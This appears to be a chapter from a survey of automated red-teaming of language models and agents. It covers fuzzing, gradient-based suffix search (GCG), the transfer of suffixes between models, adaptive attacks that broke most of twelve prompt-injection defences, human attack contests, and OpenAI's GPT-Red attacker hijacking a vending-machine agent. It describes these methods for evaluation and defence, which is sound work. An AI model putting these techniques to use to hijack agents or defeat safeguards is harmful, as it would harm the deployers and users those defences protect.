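The failures Noumi and colleagues met while building Inspectra are more informative than the scores. In one, the model wrote a final report that contradicted the evidence it had recorded earlier, because it had run out of room for that evidence. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In their example, the limit is 200,000 tokens, and standing instructions take 12,000 of them. If each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens, the remaining space holds fewer than seven phases (188,000 / 28,000 ≈ 6.7), and after that the earliest evidence drops out. Their remedy is to give each phase to a separate short-lived agent, which stores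 the evidence in a file and passes on a summary of 1,500 tokens, so the same space holds 125 summaries.

Another scan, which normally took less than an hour, ran for six because one tool had no time limit. The team derived a limit for tools that usually finish quickly but occasionally run for a very long time. Suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than *x* minutes is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>, where a larger α means fewer very long runs. A tool that is still running after *x* minutes then has a chance of roughly α/*x* of finishing in the next minute. If a finished run is worth *v* and each minute uses resources worth *c*, waiting is worthwhile only while *v*α/*x* is greater than *c*, so the best limit is α*v*/*c* minutes. Nobody knows *v* exactly, but the calculation shows why the limit should depend on what the result is worth.

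Some faults in testing frameworks make the target look safer than it is. When Noumi and colleagues evaluated PyRIT, it counted an attempt as a failed attack if its scorer could not judge it, including when the attempt ended in an error or the model's provider blocked the reply. If 20 of 100 attempts end this way and 10 of the other 80 succeed, the reported success rate per attempt is 10% instead of 12.5%. The true rate may be even higher, because a provider is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. A framework should report unscored attempts separately. Scorers also make the opposite mistake and count harmless replies as successful attacks.

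The model that wrote Inspectra's attack prompts once began refusing requests it had accepted a week earlier, because its provider had changed a safety filter. An unattended test would have sent fewer or weaker attacks, and the target's score might have improved even though the target hadn't changed. The team recommends starting every test with a few standard requests to check that the attacking model's behavior hasn't changed.

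Noumi and colleagues keep the testing agent within its agreed scope by having ordinary code check every action against the list of permitted targets before the action runs. A hijacked agent can still propose an action outside the scope, but the code will not carry it out.

Most of the numbers in *Agentic Security* are calculated from assumed values, and the team has no figures for how accurately Inspectra finds flaws. But the failures did happen, and several would be hard to notice in a finished report.

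### Agents that assemble the test

Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for the security company Dreadnode, say that testers using existing frameworks spend weeks putting together attacks, transformations and scorers, then start again when the results are disappointing. Their alternative is an agent that takes a request in plain language.

The tester types what to test and why. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 transformations and 130 scorers, then runs the test. Some of the transformations come from PyRIT. The agent sorts the findings by severity and matches them to lists such as OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE's ATLAS. The tester can then ask the agent to try another attack or to concentrate on goals that the attacks partly achieved.

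In a trial on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025, the agent reached an attack success rate of about 85% without any human-written code. It is unclear from the paper's abstract whether this is a share of attempts or of goals, so the figure cannot be compared with other published rates. Dreadnode was also testing its own software, and the target was a single model without the filters, documents and tools of a finished product. The trial shows that an agent can assemble a working test from a request, but not that it finds more than a specialist with PyRIT would, since the model may have been easy to break.

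A tester who builds a test by hand knows which attacks it left out, but one who lets an agent choose the attacks has to work this out from the log. A request such as "test this for data leaks" also doesn't set a minimum for what the agent must cover. Dreadnode's agent records every exchange, so the omissions can be identified, but somebody still has to do this before signing a statement about coverage.

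### What a default scan leaves out

Default inputs go out of date. Two of PyRIT's ten scenarios draw by default on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests from 2024. Developers can train their models to refuse these requests, or may do so by accident when the collection ends up in the training data. The model then does well on the scan because it was trained on them. A tester can check for this by writing new requests of the same kind and difficulty. If a model refuses 98% of the published requests and 80% of the new ones, the 80% figure is the better guide to how it will respond to an attacker.

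Attack techniques become outdated, just as the requests do. A scanner keeps sending some attacks that current models easily resist, and its default settings may leave out harder ones. For example, PyRIT's scenario for the Foundry service offers 25 strategies graded as easy, moderate or difficult, but runs only the easy ones by default.

Running several tools helps less than it might seem to, because their tests overlap. One PyRIT scenario copies garak's encoding probe and uses the same data, and Noumi and colleagues found that promptfoo's catalogue overlaps heavily with PyRIT's. Giskard can run garak and DeepTeam alongside its own scanner, but its *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* warns that a clean result from all three "still only means these attacks did not work".

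The most serious omission is usually the way the system is deployed. A dishonest applicant can attack the recruiter's CV-reading system only by submitting a CV, but a scanner connected to its chat window can try hundreds of jailbreaks without ever submitting one. None of the ten scenarios in PyRIT's June 2026 list plants instructions in a document for the target to read. PyRIT can run such a test, but the tester has to build it.

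A scorer that reads only the agent's reply can also get the result wrong. The agent may have already changed the shortlist when it replies that it will not approve a candidate, or it may announce a change that it never made. To score both cases correctly, the tester needs a working copy of the system, with realistic documents and the same tools and permissions, and a scorer that checks the shortlist.

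## Generating test inputs by mutation and by gradient

Stored attacks go out of date, so testers also need ways to produce new ones. There are too many possible inputs to try at random, so testers change an existing input and use feedback from the target to decide which changes to keep. Fuzzing, which comes from software testing, and suffix search, which comes from machine learning research, both work this way. They differ mainly in the feedback they use. Most fuzzers for language models use only whether an attack worked, whereas suffix search uses numbers from inside the model to measure whether a failed attack came closer to working.

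### Fuzzing ordinary software

A fuzzer runs a program on a long series of partly random inputs to find ones that make it crash or misbehave. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to 1990 and divides it into four steps. The tester first supplies some starting inputs, known as seeds. The fuzzer then selects a seed, makes a small change to it (a mutation) and runs the program on the result. If the input makes the program crash or follow a new path, it joins the seeds. The fuzzer then selects again.

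To fuzz a program that opens pictures, a tester might supply a dozen ordinary pictures as seeds and let the fuzzer flip a few bits at a time. Almost all the resulting files are useless, so most modern fuzzers find the few worth keeping by measuring code coverage, the share of the program's code that has run so far.

Suppose a faulty piece of code runs only if a file begins with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes a little more code run, so the fuzzer keeps that file and moves on to the next byte. It needs at most 256 tries for each byte, or about 1,000 in all.

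Much cruder feedback can still help. According to *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), the signal only has to correlate with progress towards the tester's goal.

Language models can also mutate test inputs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) uses a model to rewrite inputs for conventional programs and measures success by how much more code they reach than a standard fuzzer's inputs do.

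### What replaces code coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a language model because the first prompt already runs nearly all the code. The software performs much the same calculations whether a user asks about recipes or weapons. Testers also can't rely on crashes to detect a successful jailbreak, because a jailbreak doesn't cause one.

Researchers first tried counting neurons, the small calculating units inside the model, instead of lines of code. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered once its output passes a threshold for at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures of this kind on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search produced only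 4.56% more error-causing inputs according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction. A gain this small would rarely justify the heavy computation needed to track every neuron in a large model. The measures were better at showing how varied a set of tests was.

GPTFuzzer (Yu et al., 2023) uses the success of each attack as feedback. Its seeds are jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a gap where the tester can insert any request. GPTFuzzer selects a template, rewords it, inserts a harmful question and sends the result to the target. A second model judges whether the reply shows a successful jailbreak. If it does, GPTFuzzer adds the reworded template to the seeds. Otherwise, it discards the template.

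How a fuzzer selects templates matters because some work far better than others. A fuzzer that always picks the most successful template soon produces many variants of one idea, while one that picks at random wastes many attempts on templates that rarely work. GPTFuzzer mostly picks successful templates but sometimes returns to ones it has seldom used.

Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when they started from templates that had failed. The templates GPTFuzzer found also worked on models not used in the search, with success rates of 61% for Google's Bard and 90% for Claude 2. These rates are shares of the harmful questions, not of all the attempts made during the search.

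Those models are now obsolete, but the work shows why a retest has to vary the original attack. A template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 failed on the next because OpenAI had improved the model's refusals, but a slightly changed template worked on both. The group's 2024 follow-up, *LLM-Fuzzer*, again found severe weaknesses in many safety-trained models, both open and commercial.

Later fuzzers kept much of this design. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) follows the same workflow and keeps a new template if it gets a harmful answer to at least one question.

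Feedback of this kind works poorly when the target refuses almost everything. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronFuzz* that most mutated prompts then receive the same verdict, although some may have weakened the model's resistance much more than others. If one mutant in 10,000 succeeds, the fuzzer will typically collect thousands of identical refusals before its first success, with nothing to indicate which failed mutants to build on. This is like guessing all four bytes at once in the picture file example. A larger query budget allows more guesses without making them better informed. Each failure also requires generating and judging a complete reply.

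Xu and colleagues get more informative feedback from the model's internal activity. They identify neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests and turn those neurons' activity into a continuous score. The fuzzer can then rank two prompts that would both fail to jailbreak the model, before the model generates any output. On five open models, the method found jailbreaks more often than competing methods, by up to 48 percentage points. The tester needs the model's weights to compute the score.

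A fuzzer can also find many failures that are all alike. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that must produce varied prompts and find failures in all six of its harm categories, which include data theft and misuse of tools. With the same query budget on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, human experts found 12, and the best competing automated method found 23.

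In this search, a category counts as covered only after an attack in it succeeds. That rule makes sense for a search meant to find failures everywhere, but it makes coverage a poor measure of testing effort. A category in which the target resisted 1,000 good attacks would count as uncovered, just as if nobody had tested it.

### Testing without a known right answer

A crash is easy to recognise, but somebody has to decide whether a language model's reply is a failure. Testers do not know all the correct outputs in advance, so they often have nothing to compare a reply with. ETSI (2024), a European standards body, discusses this problem in a report on security testing of AI and describes two techniques from ordinary software testing that can help.

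In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. ETSI's example is the sine function, for which sin *x* = sin(*x* + 2π). A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still run a program on 1.3 and on 1.3 + 2π. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

A similar relation for the recruiter's system is that text invisible to human readers should not change a candidate's score. The tester submits a CV with and without a hidden line and compares the two scores, without needing to know what score the candidate deserved. For the homework tutor, translating a request into French should not change whether the tutor writes the essay.

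Such a test can miss failures. If the tutor writes the essay in both languages, the relation holds and the tutor passes, although it has broken its rule twice. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a single mismatch proves little and the tester has to compare rates. ETSI considers useful relations hard to find in complex settings, where it is often unclear how a change in the input should affect the output.

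Differential testing gives the same inputs to the target and a reference system, and treats any difference in behaviour as a possible fault in the target. A school could send 500 requests to the current tutor and to last year's version, then read only the replies where one refused and the other complied. This saves a lot of reading and is a convenient way to check an update.

The reference system has faults of its own, as ETSI warns. A correct target looks faulty wherever the reference is wrong, and the comparison misses any fault that both systems share. Two versions of one tutor probably share many faults. Comparing the tutor with another company's product would reduce this overlap but produce many more differences that are only matters of taste.

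ETSI's report covers individual machine learning components and leaves out how they work together in a larger system. It also tells testers to check that a system has not been built to recognise test inputs and treat them specially.

ETSI cites DeepXplore, a 2017 method that combines differential testing with gradients. It uses the gradients of two neural networks to find inputs that the networks classify differently.

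### Searching for a suffix by gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to find jailbreaks automatically. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and changes only that suffix during the search. The suffix is a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

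Any such search needs a number to improve. One candidate is the probability that the model writes a particular harmful answer. But a request usually has many possible answers, and a suffix that produces one of them may be no use for other requests. Zou and colleagues instead try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has started this way tends to continue. The search looks for the suffix *s* that gives the lowest value of

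*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here *x* is everything else the model reads, including the request; *y* is the chosen opening of the reply; and *p* is the probability that the model writes exactly that opening. The loss *L* falls as the opening becomes more likely.

Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole opening is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, and the loss is 6.9. If a different suffix raises each token's probability to 0.6, the opening's probability rises to 0.006 and the loss falls to 5.1. The model would still almost never begin this way, so a fuzzer that uses only verdicts would probably record both suffixes as failures, even though the lower loss shows that the second is better.

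The search improves the suffix by replacing one token at a time. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has a million possible replacements at each step, far too many to try. It therefore uses the gradient to estimate how each one would change the loss. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the model's internal calculations, which is impossible without the weights. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore calculates the exact loss for a sample of promising replacements and keeps the best.

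Gradient search takes a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues cite 500 steps with 512 candidates at each step, or 256,000 evaluations for a suffix of only 20 tokens. An evaluation takes less computing than a full attempt because the model does not have to write a reply. But there are still 256 times as many evaluations as attempts in a 1,000-attempt test, so the search is practical only on hardware that the tester controls.

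One optimised suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A low loss does not guarantee success, because a model can agree to a request and then write something harmless. A person or a program still has to score the replies.

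### How much the gradient helps

Gradient attacks have been very effective against image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and dependent on extensive tuning, and say that expert humans routinely do better. They call gradient-based attacks "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can cause a large and unpredictable change in a model's behaviour. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, although they broke one published defence with gradients.

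Suffix searches need tuning, so a search may fail because the model is robust or because the tester set it up badly. Someone reading the test report can't tell which from the success rate.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a method that doesn't need access to the model's weights. The comparison used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and team messages. Each of the 80 test cases paired an innocent task with an attacker's goal and placed the attack text in something the agent would read while doing the task. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action.

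The competing method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one language model to write readable injections and another to score how the agent responds. The search continues from the attempts with the best scores. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials and GCG in about 24%. TAP was also faster, averaging 0.6 hours per run compared with 1.5 for GCG. When the search had to find one injection that worked across many tasks, TAP averaged 2.4 hours and GCG 21.9.

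Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens and left the rest of GCG unchanged. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the standard one in about 25%. The random version still used the loss to choose among the candidates, so the graded score seems to have been the useful part of the method, and the gradient seems to have added little or nothing. This comparison covered only one small model, but Hofer and colleagues cite similar results for jailbreaks.

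TAP's scoring model also made errors. It identified every successful attack on Qwen3-4B, but only 52% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. A search can make progress with feedback this poor, but a tester who reported those scores as results would have claimed nearly twice as many successes as there were.

### Transfer to models with closed weights

A suffix transfers if a tester optimises it on one model and it also works on another, such as a commercial model with closed weights. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on five commercial models using 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

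| Target | No suffix | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These results made the attack famous because its inventors had never seen the weights of any of the five models. But the last column allows several tries for each request, and PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because an attack on it counted as successful if any of eight replies was harmful. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, so the suffixes may have been transferring between related models. Transfer also got worse later in the search even though the loss did not rise, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specific to the open models.

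Later measurements are mostly lower. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% against GPT-3.5 and 17% against GPT-4, and only 9% against Llama 2, the model the suffixes were made for. The tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the fall since 2023 came from better safeguards.

Hofer and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence for prompt injection, because they took suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. The suffixes succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes meant to work across many tasks. All of these models date from 2025, so the results do not cover the newest models.

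Adversarial suffixes do not always transfer well, even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) found that they transferred much less well between a model and a version of it with a small amount of extra training. However, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a stronger attack that also used intermediate versions saved during the open model's training. Its suffix succeeded in 63.9% of cases on a related model with a similar defence, while a standard GCG suffix never succeeded. The stronger attack also never succeeded against models from substantially different families. Transfer is therefore a greater concern for companies that build on an openly published model and its published defence than for those whose model is not closely related to any public one.

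In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why these differences occur. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. A suffix tended to transfer if it pushed the activity strongly away from that direction, and requests that produced little activity along it to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

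Within a single model, some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Transfer between models could also be stronger in one direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which was easier to break, than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Results from testing one suffix on a handful of requests could therefore vary widely.

In 2024, ETSI considered the transfer of adversarial inputs between models reliable enough to justify building a database of them. Newer evidence suggests that a database of suffixes would need separate entries for each model family, and that these would need frequent replacement. If a closed model resists a collection of published suffixes, the most likely explanation is that they were made for other models. Its developer can learn more by running the search on the model itself.

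Keeping the weights secret gives less protection against attacks written in ordinary language. The readable templates that Xu and colleagues optimised on open models succeeded 44% of the time on average across six commercial models, and 60% when success with any of the best five templates counted. Those jailbreaks only had to make a model produce harmful text, while the injections in AgentDojo had to make an agent carry out a specific action, so comparing the 44% with AgentDojo's 2% exaggerates the advantage of readable text. But a tester without the weights can also revise readable text after each refusal, which isn't possible with a suffix copied from another model.

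## Attackers that adapt to the target

A tester can learn from each refusal and rewrite the next attack accordingly, which isn't possible with a fixed list of attacks.

Suppose the company behind the recruiter's CV-reading system collects 500 hidden lines that have fooled similar systems, adds a filter, and finds that none of them now gets a candidate an interview. The filter may recognise instructions hidden in a CV, or only phrases that the 500 lines share. Either kind of filter would stop all 500, so the company will find out which kind it has only when somebody tries a line that isn't on the list.

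Nasr and colleagues found that researchers usually test a new defence only on attacks published earlier, often against other models, or with a general search such as GCG that they haven't adjusted to the defence. Such tests can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a system is. Nasr and colleagues ran 80 test cases from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The benchmark's standard attack text never worked, but attacks that a search program kept revising worked in 75% of the cases.

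### Propose, observe, score, revise

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly submits an input, observes how the target responds, scores how close the result came to the goal, and revises the input. For the recruiter's system, a tester might submit a CV and see the candidate's rating rise from three to five out of ten. That is still too low for an interview, but the tester now knows which version to work on.

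An attacker can also adapt to the design of a defence. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on the open model Llama 3.3 70B with a search that used no information about MELON, and succeeded in 76% of scenarios. When they gave the search a full description of MELON, the success rate rose to 95%. A company that keeps its defence secret may face the lower rate for a while, but because designs leak, it should plan for the higher one.

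### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences. Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate filter model to catch malicious text. The other two, including MELON, run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The team used four families of attacker:

- **Gradient search** works as described in the previous section. The team tried it on only one defence.
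- **Reinforcement learning** uses a language model to write attacks. Each attack gets a score, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more attacks like the high-scoring ones.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them, much as a fuzzer does. A second model rates each failed attempt, so the search gets more than a yes or no. It could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario.
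- **People** attacked the defences in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so no defence faced all four. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the scorer had not counted failures as successes.

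MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for attacks on AgentDojo, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Prompt Sandwiching is a much simpler defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model's attention on the task. For this defence and a similar one, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for the search, though the results depended on the model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack worked in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

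| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

MetaSecAlign removed most of the risk measured with the fixed attack, but it mainly slowed the attacker who used the search. The median number of attempts before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The extra attempts might matter to a company that watches for failed attacks and closes accounts quickly.

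The two columns also differ in the number of attempts. The fixed attack was a single text, while the search made hundreds of attempts, and repetition alone would raise the success rate somewhat. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, separated the effect of adaptation from that of repetition in an experiment at OpenAI. They gave an attacking model the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it saw each result before writing the next attack. The sequence broke the target in more of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries, which shows that adaptation helps beyond the effect of repetition.

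Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results. They tested each defence largely on the benchmark its developers had used, so attack success rates of 71% against one and 96% against another may reflect different tasks. They also put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, so a 96% rate doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 96% of the time.

PIGuard, the filter with that 71%, did best of the four, but it also blocked ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without the filter and 39% with it. A filter that blocks half of an assistant's legitimate work will also stop some attacks, but few customers would keep using it.

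The study left out one important group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions then cannot add a step to the plan, so the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that these designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it knows what to do. Still, their results are evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack, and provide little evidence about software that takes the decision away from the model.

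### What contests between people measure

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, then watched its reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Nobody told them which challenges had a defence. At least one person beat every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the human figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, while the search had a single run in each and was not restarted if it got stuck. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

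Success rates per attempt are even harder to interpret in an open contest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of effort, since a filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts met both conditions.

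Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Claude in 13. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts can therefore still fail in about a third of scenarios if enough people keep trying. For all the models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest closed, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

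These rates do not describe finished products, because the organisers had asked suppliers to switch off their filters and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. Participants could also see the whole conversation before the point of attack, which an outsider attacking by email could not.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester therefore learns more from a fixed list if its attacks succeeded against a model at least as robust as the target. Many public lists are built from attacks on weaker models, partly because developers and researchers withhold the attacks that still work. Dziemian and colleagues published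 only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model.

Lists also go out of date, so Gray Swan has made the contest a regular event. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty on the agents that companies deploy. Such a bounty can test the filters and permissions that the earlier contest left out.

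### GPT-Red

Human testers are expensive, and even a large contest covers only a few dozen scenarios, so developers have begun training models to carry out the attacks. OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser with automated attackers, then retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much more powerful attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing. In a typical round, the defender has an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files. The attacker has a harmful goal and may change one thing the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if its attack succeeds within the rules, and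 the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training then adjusts both models. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

Wallace and colleagues report that an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so they used many defenders. The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

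The best-known result comes from an internal copy of Gray Swan's contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the attacker had not simply memorised solutions.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. Andon Labs, a company that builds AI-run shops, had installed the machine. GPT-Red's goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a close simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three.

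This attack was more like a penetration test than the contest was, because it changed real prices and orders. It also shows that an attacker can rehearse out of the owner's sight, so the owner may see few failed attempts. But GPT-Red had a description of the system and a good replica of it, and an outsider would first have to build a replica. An attack on one vending machine is also weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

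In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that it had not trained on. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Its training had apparently given it some attacking skill that a strong general model lacked.

### What a 0.05% failure rate shows

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its models more robust. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Direct injections arrive in the conversation, as jailbreaks do, so the figure does not cover instructions hidden in emails or web pages.

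The figure is an average of one success per 2,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 800 attempts, the limit in the 2025 search, would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower if the successes clustered in a few weak scenarios.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, the same attacker that had produced attacks for its training. A low failure rate shows that the training worked, but another attacker might use methods that the training didn't cover. The three defences in the 2025 study that relied on training had the same weakness, because they had learned to resist particular attacks and new ones got through. GPT-5.6 learned from a far larger and more varied supply of attacks. However, GPT-Red had finished its own training before it wrote the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. It could revise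 an attack during a test, but it had not learned GPT-5.6's weaknesses over a long period of training, as it had with earlier models.

OpenAI replies that it measured success on held-out environments, meaning tasks and settings that it had kept out of the training. This rules out the simplest worry, that GPT-5.6 had memorised the right response to each test case. But the attacker was the same as in training, so GPT-5.6 may still do badly against other attackers.

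Other tests by Wallace and colleagues give a fuller picture of GPT-5.6:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, new environments | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Stored direct injections from an attacker that specialised in one technique | About 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks, and attacks in unfamiliar kinds of task | From 11% to just under 50% |
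| People's attacks from the 2025 contest | 0% |

The fourth row shows the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole groups of tasks, including all the agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, although it had not been trained on any of them. That is a real achievement, but someone who read only the 0.05% figure would not expect up to half of any set of attacks to succeed.

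Only the attacks in the last row came from people. They were written in 2025 against older models, and nobody revised them when they failed on GPT-5.6. A new contest with GPT-5.6 as the target would give much stronger evidence than this apparently perfect result.

OpenAI checked that GPT-5.6 had not become robust by refusing more legitimate requests, and found its general abilities unaffected. That is a clear advantage over a filter such as PIGuard. The tests left out the safeguards around the model in a product, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than GPT-Red did in the contest's scenarios.

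### People against automated attackers

In 2025, people scored 100% and the automated search scored 69%, while in 2026 people scored 13% and GPT-Red scored 84%. Automated attackers improved a great deal in between, but most of the fall in the human score comes from a different way of counting.

The 100% is the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. The 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates. It cannot be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because participants in Gray Swan's contest together succeeded in 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and so must have succeeded in at least that share against GPT-5.1. The 13% is therefore not evidence that a crowd would do worse than GPT-Red.

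The conditions differed too. GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5, and could query its target while working on each scenario. It often had access to the target's token probabilities as well, which was more access than the contest gave people. The participants did not know which model they were attacking and divided their time among 13 models. GPT-5.1 was added only in the contest's second main wave, so people also had less time to study it.

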